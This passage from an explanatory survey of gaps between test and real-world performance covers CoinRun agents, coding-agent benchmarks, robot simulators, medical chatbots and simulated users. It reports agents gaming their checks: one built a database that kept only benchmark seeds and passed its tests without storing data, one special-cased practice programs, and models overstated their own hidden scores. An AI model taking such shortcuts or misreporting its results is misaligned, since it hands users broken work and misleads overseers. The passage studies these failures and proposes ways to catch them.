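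One remedy is to vary whatever shouldn't affect the system's output, without guessing what the system has learned. The county could photograph deer at all hours, in different places and with different cameras. Dawn light would then stop predicting the labels, even if none of the engineers had thought of it as a problem. But somebody still has to decide what to vary, and the people who generated CoinRun levels varied almost everything except the coin's position, which turned out to matter.

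Stress tests let developers look for particular weaknesses in a trained system. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, which the county could use as follows:

- *Stratified tests* split an ordinary test set into groups and compare the scores. The engineers could separate the photographs by hour.
- *Shifted tests* use data from a different distribution, such as photographs taken in November or with added noise.
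- *Contrastive tests* change one thing about an example and check whether the answer changes as it should. The engineers could brighten a dawn photograph to look like noon, or erase the deer and leave the light alone.

Stratified tests would find nothing if every deer photograph were taken at dawn, because the other groups would contain no deer. Contrastive tests would still work, as long as the engineers thought of altering the light.

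A stress test can also distinguish only between rules that produce different results on it. Moving the coin showed that Langosco and colleagues' agent wasn't going for the coin, but the agent could still have been going for the wall at the end of the level or simply running right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet another part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The system had learned two different wrong rules, which moving the coin alone would not have revealed.

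A third approach is to train an *ensemble*, a group of models that differ only in arbitrary details, and look for inputs on which they disagree. Nobody has to guess the competing rules or label the inputs first. If ten deer classifiers disagree on 200 of 100,000 new photographs, a person needs to look at only those 200. The engineers may learn from them what they overlooked, and can add them to the next training set.

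But while disagreement between the models shows that the data fit more than one rule, agreement is much weaker evidence, because the models may all have learned the easiest wrong rule instead of the intended one. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour across several random seeds, so the agents in an ensemble would all have run to the right. Retraining a model a few dozen times also explores only some of the rules it could learn, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their own procedure a conservative indicator.

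Sometimes developers have not decided which rule they want the system to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the goal was to reach a line rather than something yellow, and nothing in the training levels could have settled which was intended. A county that has trained its warning sign only on deer would also have to decide whether the sign should light up for an elk.

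### Software that worked on the practice cases

AI agents that write software raise the same problem in a different form. These language models write, run and revise code with little supervision, usually until it passes the tests available to them. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well their work performs outside those tests. Its 26 engineering tasks include speeding up a database, designing an aircraft and turning technical drawings into three-dimensional models. Agents have 4 to 18 hours per task and can practise on some cases, but a separate program grades their final work on hidden ones.

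Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. For the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, Cole and colleagues used the same formula to grade the same finished work on the practice cases and the hidden cases. The work scored 18 points higher on the practice cases, on a scale where 0 is the starting point given to the agent and 100 is an estimate of what is achievable. They call this difference the "deployment gap", although the hidden cases were also part of a test and none of the work had been deployed.

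The size of the gap depends on how the practice cases relate to the hidden ones:

| Practice cases | Tasks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 points |

The gaps behind these averages vary widely between tasks. Where the cases came from the same source, two software tasks account for more than four-fifths of the total gap, and the average gap for the other seven is only 2.2 points. In one of the two, agents had to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the part that runs every program, and it measured its progress on those same programs.

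More practice programs of the same kind would probably have helped here. A shortcut for one program helps little when there are a thousand others, so a larger set would have favoured a faster interpreter. More CoinRun levels can't help in this way, because running right works on every one of them.

One of the tasks designed to have different cases in the practice and hidden data is closer to CoinRun. Agents had to process vibration recordings so that a simple classifier could recognise faulty bearings, including on machines that were not in the practice data. Every submission got a perfect score on the practice data, but the average on the hidden machines was 33, so the practice score could not show which methods would work on new machines. The gap between practice and hidden scores was 67 points on this task and 70 on another, which involved filling in missing parts of satellite images of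 new regions. Without these two tasks, the average gap falls from 23.8 to 9.0 points for tasks with different cases, and from 18 to 12 for all tasks.

Cole and colleagues warn that a gap alone doesn't prove that agents fitted their work too closely to the practice cases, because the hidden cases may be harder. They checked this on a task of designing concrete buildings, where they could also score the best known designs. The agents' gap was 0.107 larger than that of the best known designs on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. Harder cases therefore don't explain the whole gap, but this check covers only one task and six of the models.

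Practice scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the one with the best practice score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half the gain from picking the one with the best hidden score. Practice scores were much less useful for deciding whether the work was ready, since one software attempt in seven passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

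The models were also poor at predicting their scores on the hidden cases. When Cole and colleagues gave them the records of their own attempts, the models overestimated these scores by an average of 21 points. They forecast a gap of 5.5 points between practice and hidden cases, less than a third of the real gap.

Cole and colleagues found that agents told to check their work more carefully got no better hidden scores than agents simply asked for improvements. They took 192 finished submissions for two of the tasks and gave each another hour of work under the two instructions. The stricter one also told the agent to compare every change with the existing version on the practice cases, and to keep the original if nothing did better. Agents given this instruction left their work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others. Of the 92 runs that made the work worse, 80 had a practice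 score that stayed level or rose, because the practice cases couldn't expose the fault.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, at 35 points. In the task that starts from technical drawings, it reproduced two practice parts exactly but scored 0.14 out of 1 on a similar hidden flange and zero on a hidden bracket. It would have ranked fifth of the fourteen models instead of eighth if graded on the practice cases.

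The benchmark probably exaggerates how badly agents do in general, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models already did well on. Its tasks are also artificial, so the 18 points don't estimate how much worse AI-written software performs for customers. The comparison between practice and hidden cases is more informative, because both test the same piece of work.

### A database that did not keep its data

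A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a name, or key, so that a program can retrieve it later. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build such stores from scratch, each for a particular workload. The agents repeatedly revised their code to make it faster, and a test checked that the store returned every value correctly.

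After about a dozen rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster. A human reviewer was surprised and read the code. The test values came from a widely used benchmark, YCSB, which computes each value from the key and a small starting number, or seed. The agent had written a store that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a program requested it. Every answer was correct, so the store passed the test without ever storing the values.

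The saving can be large. One specification in the paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes in all, and a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. The seeds for that many keys would take up only 4 gigabytes, so they would fit in memory, which the computer can access much faster than a disk.

As with the two CoinRun rules, "return the stored value" and "recompute the value" get the same score on this benchmark. A billion more reads would all have returned the correct value. But a customer's photographs or bank records can't be recomputed from a seed, so the store would have failed as soon as someone used it for real data.

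Liu and colleagues recommend test values that contain randomness hidden from the agent, and one such value is enough to show the fault. A design that keeps only 16 bytes for a key can return at most 2¹²⁸ different values for it, while there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes. Its chance of returning a random one correctly is therefore at most one in 2⁶⁷², which is effectively zero. They also suggest restarting the store during the test and limiting its memory, to check that it keeps the data.

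Another store relied on the keys being whole numbers with few gaps between them, as they were in a recording of real traffic from Meta. The agent used each number directly as a position in memory, so keys made of text, or numbers spread more widely, would have collided and returned wrong answers. Scrambling the keys before each test would expose this. But Liu and colleagues add that if the customer's keys will be consecutive numbers, the design is a legitimate way to gain speed, and the specification should state this.

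People can read code written by an AI agent, unlike the county's classifier. The reviewer found a random-number generator where there should have been a lookup, which showed what the store was doing. But the reviewer looked because the improvement was suspiciously large, and might have missed a shortcut that gave a 10% improvement. Liu and colleagues now have a separate AI agent inspect the code at regular intervals for such shortcuts and write new tests when it finds one.

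*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the store's case involved two separate gaps. The requirements didn't state that the store had to keep whatever values its users supplied (a *requirement gap*), and the test used predictable values where real ones are arbitrary (a *model gap*). Several researchers worked on both this paper and the earlier one, and both analyze the same incident, so this one isn't independent evidence that such shortcuts are common.

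Krentsel and colleagues also argue that adding automated reviewers won't close these gaps if they all work from the same requirements and tests. Cole and colleagues' experiment with an extra hour of checking is consistent with this, though it tested agents revising their own work, not separate reviewers. Krentsel and colleagues recommend comparing the software with what its users intended, and using evidence from a gradual release to correct the requirements and tests.

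In their view, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed when the system operates in an open, changing world. Certification is possible for some small, fixed problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so an engineer can test them all, and any two circuits that pass will give the same sums. The engineer would still need to test their speed, power consumption and behaviour in the heat.

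## Robots tested in simulation and in the physical world

A robot changes its own situation as it moves. If it nudges a cup while reaching for it, its next attempt starts from a different position. A fixed set of examples can't reproduce these changes, so robot developers do much of their training and testing in physics simulators, where falls don't damage hardware and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once.

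### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator stores numbers that describe a robot and its surroundings, such as the position, speed and mass of each object. It then repeats four steps many times per simulated second:

1. Receive a command from the *controller*, the program that decides how the robot moves. (Researchers usually call it a policy.)
2. Calculate the forces from the motors, from gravity and from any objects that touch.
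3. Use the forces to calculate where everything will be a moment later.
4. Generate the camera images and other sensor readings for the new situation, and send them to the controller.

A simulator calculates motion in short time steps, which introduces an error. Suppose it updates a dropped ball's position 100 times a second, each time using the ball's speed at the start of the step. After one second, the simulated ball has fallen about 5 centimetres less than the correct 4.9 metres. Updating it 1,000 times a second cuts the error to half a centimetre but takes ten times as much computing.

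Contact between objects is hard to calculate because real surfaces deform under pressure and switch between sticking and slipping. To save time, most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, and many reduce the area where they touch to a few points, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Somebody also has to measure or guess how slippery each surface is.

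A wrong guess can make a controller fail completely. Say a robot lifts a 300-gram cup by squeezing it from both sides. If each finger presses with force F and the coefficient of friction is μ, the cup stays up only if

2μF ≥ 2.9 newtons

which is the cup's weight. The simulator sets μ at 0.5, so any grip above 2.9 newtons works, and the controller learns to squeeze with 3.5. The real cups are damp, with a μ of 0.3, and need 4.9 newtons. The robot lifts every cup in simulation and drops every cup in the kitchen.

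Simulators simplify the robot too. In most, a motor delivers the requested force immediately, while real motors lag, gears have play and a draining battery weakens the whole machine. Many simulators add sensor noise of a fixed size, although a real depth camera's errors depend on distance and on the surface in view. Simulated rooms tend to be tidy, and any people in them follow simple preset movements. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robotic grasping, adds that simulators often give the controller the exact position of an object, which a real robot has to estimate from images that may be badly lit or partly blocked.

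### Robots that learned to slide along walls

A controller can come to depend on a simulator's errors, because training favours whatever scores well there. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found a case in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces used for a navigation competition that year. The task was to reach a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, whereas a real robot would stop. Controllers learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through places where no real robot could go.

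The researchers scanned a room in their laboratory, built a copy of it in Habitat and ran nine navigation models in both. With the competition's settings, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was 0.18. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) A few changes to the simulator raised it to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order before the changes and 5 after them.

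The correlation of 0.844 comes from only nine models, so its approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also searched for settings that gave a high correlation, which tends to make it higher than it would be for new models. But their explanation of the failures doesn't depend on the correlation, because anyone can check it by watching what each robot does at a wall.

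More simulated trials would only have measured the success of wall-sliding more precisely. However, some simulated routes were shorter than the shortest legitimate one, which was a warning sign much like the sudden sixfold speed-up of the database that didn't keep its data.

### The gap as a formula

For a controller π, let J(π) be its average score in some environment. The score can be the share of trials that succeed, or a total of rewards in which later ones count for less:

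J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The sim-to-real gap is then

gap(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

A positive gap means that the controller performs better in simulation than in the physical world. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value instead, which hides the direction of the error. They call this difference the *performance gap* and distinguish it from the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and physical environments.

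The same simulator error can produce different performance gaps. In the cup example, the simulator's friction is wrong by the same amount for every controller. The controller that squeezes with 3.5 newtons has a performance gap of 100 percentage points, while one that squeezes with 6 newtons succeeds both in simulation and in the physical world, so its gap is zero. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for one controller and useless for another, and a good record with past controllers doesn't guarantee a good prediction for the next.

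Small errors also grow during a task, because each movement starts from where the last one ended. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance at each step of drifting into a situation unlike those in its training. Over 50 steps, it will do so at least once in 64% of trials.

### Observations, actions, transitions and rewards

Robotics researchers often describe a task by four parts: what the controller observes, which actions it can take, how the world changes in response (the transitions) and what counts as success (the rewards). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same scheme to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. A mismatch can occur in any part:

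| Part | Example for a robot | Example for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The simulator gives the cup's exact position, but the real camera's estimate is a centimetre off | Test requests are in clean English, but users misspell words or write in Chinese |
| Actions | The simulated arm moves at once, but the real one lags | Each test tool has a distinct name, but two real ones share a name |
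| Transitions | The simulated floor is uniform, but the real one has dusty patches | Test tools always respond, but real ones time out |
| Rewards | The simulator counts a cup as delivered when it would really have tipped over | The test counts correct answers and ignores what the tools cost to use |

The navigation study contained two of these mismatches. The simulated robot could slide along walls, which was an error in the transitions. It also knew its location perfectly, while the real robot estimated its location from its wheels and motion sensors and was wrong by about 40 centimetres, twice the distance allowed at the goal. The researchers fitted a laser scanner that reduced the error to 7 centimetres, so their comparison mostly leaves out a problem that a cheaper robot would have.

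*Physical AI* (2026) recommends identifying the faulty part before changing anything, since each part has a different remedy. An engineer can look for an observation mismatch by comparing simulated and real sensor readings of the same scene. To find a faulty definition of success, the engineer has to check the simulator's scores against physical outcomes. Modeling friction more accurately wouldn't help if the simulator gave a full score for leaving a cup hanging over the edge of a table.

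### Requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo

As their main example of an observation mismatch, Liu, Chen and colleagues use results from Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*. That study took English requests that required a model to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. The researchers translated the requests but left the tools in English, then counted how often the models made an error:

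| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The models usually understood the request and picked the right tool. But when a user asked in Chinese about the weather in New York, a model might enter the city's Chinese name where the tool required "New York". To confirm this, Luo and colleagues translated everything in the requests except the words the tool needed. Errors fell sharply, and some models did at least as well as they had in English.

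Igbo, a Nigerian language with much less training data, shows why a total error rate isn't enough. The models rarely copied Igbo words into the tool inputs, which kept the total down, but a larger share of their errors were real misunderstandings. Translating the inputs into English reduced errors in Chinese and Hindi but did little for Igbo, and sometimes made the results worse.

The table probably overstates how often real tools would fail, because Luo and colleagues compared the models' output with expected English text and did not run any tools. A real weather service might accept a city's Chinese name. Developers can also reduce the problem through training. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, found that further training on correct examples substantially improved the language of the inputs and the accuracy of the calls.

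### Domain randomisation

If engineers can't make a simulator match reality, they can instead train the controller in many different simulated worlds. This is *domain randomisation*, and it works as follows:

1. List the properties that might differ in reality, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting.
2. Choose a range for each that should include the real value.
3. Before each practice attempt, draw a random value from every range and set up the simulator with those values.
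4. Adjust the controller to raise its average score across all these worlds.
5. Try the finished controller on the real robot.

If the cup's friction varies between 0.25 and 0.8, the most slippery cup needs a grip of 5.9 newtons. A controller that learns to squeeze with 6 newtons will also lift the damp cups, although nobody measured their friction.

The method spread through robotics in the late 2010s. Tobin and colleagues applied it to vision in 2017, and others soon varied the physics as well. Kadian and colleagues mention an early success by Tan and colleagues, who trained four-legged robots to walk in randomised simulations and found that the controllers were robust on real robots.

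Randomisation lengthens training, because the controller has to be trained in many more conditions. It can also make a robot overcautious. The driest cup in the example needs only 1.8 newtons, yet the robot squeezes it with 6. If the engineers widened the range to include a friction coefficient of 0.1, the robot would need 14.7 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. A robot that could detect the cup slipping could adjust its grip, but the simulator would then have to reproduce touch as well.

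The main limit, as with CoinRun's levels, is that someone has to choose what to vary. Varying friction doesn't prepare a robot for a soft cup. Varying more properties also makes it more likely that at least one range will miss the real value. If each of 20 ranges has an independent 95% chance of including the real value, the chance that they all do is only 36%.

Randomisation can still help somewhat with conditions that nobody varied. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a small language model on tool requests with deliberate faults, including misspellings, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions. They left out faults that occur while a tool is running, such as timeouts. Compared with a model trained on clean requests, this model still closed about 27% of the performance gap that those runtime faults caused, and it was just as accurate on clean requests.

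Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had become more persistent about retrying. Their test favors retrying because each fault occurs on the first call and a correct second call earns full credit. One of the faults is a rejected login, which a real tool would usually reject again. The test may therefore reward a habit that works better in the test than in real use, which is also how the wall-sliding began.

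### A real home and its simulated copy

Mao, Cao and colleagues compared simulated and real performance on household tasks in *RobotAgentBench* (October 2026). They rebuilt a real home in a simulator, recorded people steering a robot through tasks in the real home, and replayed the recordings in simulation. They then adjusted the simulated objects and physics until the simulated outcomes matched the real ones.

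Three systems took part in the comparison. InternVLA-A1.5 turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, and OpenWAM-Alpha is a related kind of model. The third, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, writes programs that move the robot. The researchers matched the number of real and simulated training demonstrations: 50 for each basic or short task, and 10 for each long task or open-ended scenario. They then tested each system on 30 instances of every selected task in each environment. The table shows the simulated score followed by the real one, out of 100:

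| Ability | InternVLA-A1.5 | OpenWAM-Alpha | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 11.8 → 10.7 | 14.5 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 33.0 |
| Finding out what needs doing | 1.2 → **1.7** | 0.8 → 0.0 | 38.4 → 33.3 |
| Choosing the object a user needs | 12.5 → 10.0 | 12.5 → **15.0** | 45.8 → 44.2 |
| Recovering from mistakes | 20.8 → 15.0 | 5.5 → 5.3 | 24.1 → **25.0** |
| Coping with disturbances | 42.7 → 30.0 | 9.2 → **10.5** | 26.8 → 24.0 |
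| Average of the five | 17.8 → 13.5 | 8.5 → 8.2 | 34.2 → 31.9 |
| Open-ended scenarios | 1.4 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 8.7 → 6.0 |

Most scores were lower in the real home, which Mao and colleagues attribute to more complex physical interactions and more visual clutter. The real score was higher in 4 of the 15 comparisons of single abilities (in bold), but these increases may well be due to chance. For example, if there were 120 trials, 30 for each of the benchmark's four selection tasks, OpenWAM-Alpha's rise from 12.5 to 15.0 corresponds to 18 correct choices instead of 15.

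OpenWAM-Alpha's average barely changed, but this is little evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a score of 8.5 can't fall far. The clearest warning is InternVLA-A1.5's fall from 42.7 to 30.0 when people moved things or the lighting changed. Its simulated score was the second highest in the table, after Codex's 45.8, and it lost more points than any other system.

The three systems' averages fall in the same order in both environments, though two random orderings of three systems would match one time in six. Anyone who used the simulator to choose between the two learned models for handling objects or for the open-ended scenarios would have picked the one that did worse in the real home.

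Matching the number of demonstrations keeps either environment from having more training data. But if the learned models trained on simulated demonstrations for one test and real ones for the other, as the design suggests, their results don't show how well a controller trained in simulation works unchanged on a real robot. Codex's results are easier to interpret because it writes programs instead of imitating demonstrations. The real tests took place in the environment that the simulator was built to match, so the gap between simulated and real results might be larger in another home.

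### Ranking controllers and predicting their success

Developers use simulators to find out which of several controllers is best and also to predict how often one will succeed. A simulator can be good at either without being good at the other. Here are two invented simulators and four controllers:

| Controller | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 52% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 91% |
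| 3 | 90% | 95% | 89% |
| 4 | 92% | 96% | 87% |

Simulator A ranks the controllers in the correct order, but a developer relying on it would think controller 1 works half the time, when it almost always fails. Simulator B's estimates are all within six points of the real results, but they put the three good controllers in reverse order.

Most studies report a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line. It is 1 for A and 0.997 for B, so it reveals neither problem. Adding 20 points to every simulated score wouldn't change it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can also be unstable when controllers have similar real success rates. It discusses two alternatives. Spearman correlation compares only the rankings, and is 0.2 for B. *Mean maximum rank violation* takes each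 controller's most serious misordering, measured by the difference in real success, and averages the results. It is 2.5 percentage points for B, so choosing the wrong controller would reduce real success only slightly.

In some recent simulators, robots' success rates correlate strongly with those in the physical world and are close to them in value. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from real ones, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates across three tasks, with most points close to the line where the two rates are equal. The points cover four kinds of controller at several levels of difficulty, so part of the correlation may only reflect that hard conditions are hard in both environments.

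Researchers are also building simulators that don't use equations for forces, but learn from recordings to predict the video a robot's cameras would show after each command. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations with real results on four tasks, though scores were slightly higher in the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes a simulator based on Google's video model Veo that underestimated how often robots succeeded, although its results had a correlation of 0.86 with real ones across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions. Since the errors go in both directions, developers can't correct for them by lowering all simulator scores by a standard amount.

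The survey also cites a correlation of 0.989 for RoboWorld, a learned video simulator in which another AI model judges whether the robot succeeded. Such results support using these simulators to compare controllers similar to those studied, but they don't show that a convincing video is accurate. In WorldArena, another study the survey covers, the visual quality of learned simulators was only weakly to moderately related to their usefulness for robots. For agents that control robots by writing code, as Codex does, most published results come from simulation alone.

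Engineers can correct a simulator's estimate of a robot's success rate by repeating some of the simulated trials with a real robot. Suppose a controller succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated trials. Engineers recreate 50 of those trials, and the real robot succeeds in 30 of them, compared with 40 in simulation. The simulator's success rate was 20 percentage points too high in these paired trials, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

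How much the simulated trials help depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual trials. With 50 real trials alone, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.6, close to the highest possible with these numbers, a very large number of simulated trials can reduce the margin to about 11 points. If the correlation is 0.2, the margin stays above 13. In tests described in the survey, SureSim, a method that combines real and simulated trials in this way, was no more precise than real trials alone when the correlation was low. The engineers also need to run the paired trials with the controller they plan to release, because a correction measured on a firm grip would be wrong for a weak one.

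## Chatbots tested with simulated users and with people

Users are the hardest part of a chatbot's surroundings to simulate, because they leave things out, misread answers and ignore advice. Developers often avoid the problem by giving the chatbot complete questions written in advance, or by having a second language model play the user. Researchers have recently compared both methods with tests with real people, and the results differed considerably.

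### Medical advice with and without a person

About one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how well this works, with 1,298 people selected to represent the demographics of British adults. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

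Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each with symptoms, a medical history and everyday details. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue, while his recent exams are a distraction. He has bleeding around the brain and should go to hospital immediately.

Participants played the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and VentureBeat's *Just add humans* report these results:

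| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | no worse than with a chatbot |

People with a chatbot were therefore worse at naming a condition than people without one. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 325 people, and even with one scenario per person the 95% margin on the difference would be about 7.5 percentage points. The observed difference was at least 12.5. (Accounts of the study disagree about how many of the ten scenarios each person received.)

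Most of the attention went to how well the models named conditions, but a patient's safety depends more on choosing the right action. The models alone chose the right action an average of 56.3% of the time, so someone who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have done the wrong thing more than four times in ten. In *AI in primary care*, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) add that people tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were, with or without a chatbot.

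### Where the right answer was lost

The GPT-4o results show roughly where performance dropped. The model named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points before the model made a suggestion, and by at least another 31 between its suggestions and the participants' answers.

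Missing information explains part of the loss. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway, but not exactly where the pain was or how often it came. A doctor would probably have asked where it hurt, but the model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

Wording also affected the answers. GPT-4o treated one description of a headache as an emergency and a nearly identical one as minor. Angell and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they paraphrased harmful questions. A test that words each question only one way can't measure this sensitivity.

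Even when the model suggested the right condition, people often failed to choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants named about 1.33 in their answers. If at most one suggestion per conversation was relevant and people had picked 1.33 of the 2.2 at random, they would have kept the relevant one about 60% of the time, and about 40% of GPT-4o's users would have named a relevant condition. The actual figure was lower. This calculation mixes averages from different models, but it suggests that participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

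According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers read 30 conversations closely and found incomplete or incorrect descriptions from participants and some misleading or incorrect answers from the models. Thirty conversations are enough to show that both problems occur, but too few to estimate precisely how common each is.

The participants were also acting. Real patients might leave out less, because a person with gallstones knows where it hurts without a script. But someone in severe pain may describe it badly, according to the user-experience specialist Nathalie Volkheimer, quoted in VentureBeat. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

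All three models have since been superseded. The researchers also tested them without the background instructions that consumer products such as ChatGPT use to shape their replies, and did not test models that reason before answering, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. But when the tested models had the full case, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much with identifying conditions. To improve on these results, a newer model would have to get more information from people and explain its suggestions better. The researchers expect a medical chatbot for the public would need to ask for information itself instead of relying on the user to know what matters.

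Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed well on its own.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

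The Oxford researchers compared their human results with two tests that didn't involve human participants. One was MedQA, a collection of questions based on medical licensing exams. The models did well on it, but not in their conversations with people. Exam questions supply the facts, so however many are used, they don't test whether a model can get those facts from someone who doesn't know which ones are important.

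The other test replaced the participants with a language model. The researchers told it to play a patient, put the scenario into everyday language, keep its messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

Simulated patients were a better warning than the exam, since they reproduced about 34 points of the 60-point fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. But a developer who relied on them would still have been far too optimistic, expecting most users to name a relevant condition when only about a third did.

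### How a simulated user works

Simulated users are now common in tests of customer-service agents, which can look up and change orders as well as talk. A widely used benchmark, τ-bench, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each test runs as follows:

1. A language model receives a customer's goal and personal details. For example, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. Some tasks add a personality, such as "detail-oriented".
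2. The agent receives the shop's policies and access to its database, but doesn't see the customer's instructions.
3. The simulated customer writes a message, and the agent replies or uses one of its tools.
4. They continue until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
5. A program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

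The main attraction of simulated users is that they save people's time. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 31 simulators on each of 165 tasks, which takes at least 5,115 conversations. In a similar study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, people would have needed about 800 hours for Zhou and colleagues' conversations.

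With simulated users, developers can also rerun the same tasks after every change to their software without recruiting anyone. Bad advice to a simulated patient harms no one, so simulation is useful for testing early versions that are not ready for the public.

### Customers who are too helpful

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task and GPT-5.2 always acting as the agent. This let them compare how people and simulators behaved and, separately, how each group judged the agent's work.

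GPT-4o wrote very differently from the human customers:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change the request or try another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they come from matching words and phrases, but the conversations show the same pattern. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The simulated customer gave full details in complete sentences and finished in three turns. The human customer typed fragments, ran into an error when the agent tried to identify the account, and took eight turns.

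A helpful customer makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. At that rate, failures would appear about 40% less common than with people.

Chatbots succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than they did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, since their behaviour was not especially realistic. A simulator that was too cooperative but sometimes lost track of its assigned goal could therefore match the human success rate by accident.

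Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely simulated users matched people. Human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, probably because developers train chatbots to be clear and cooperative, while real customers are often unclear and uncooperative.

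### Deciding whether the agent succeeded

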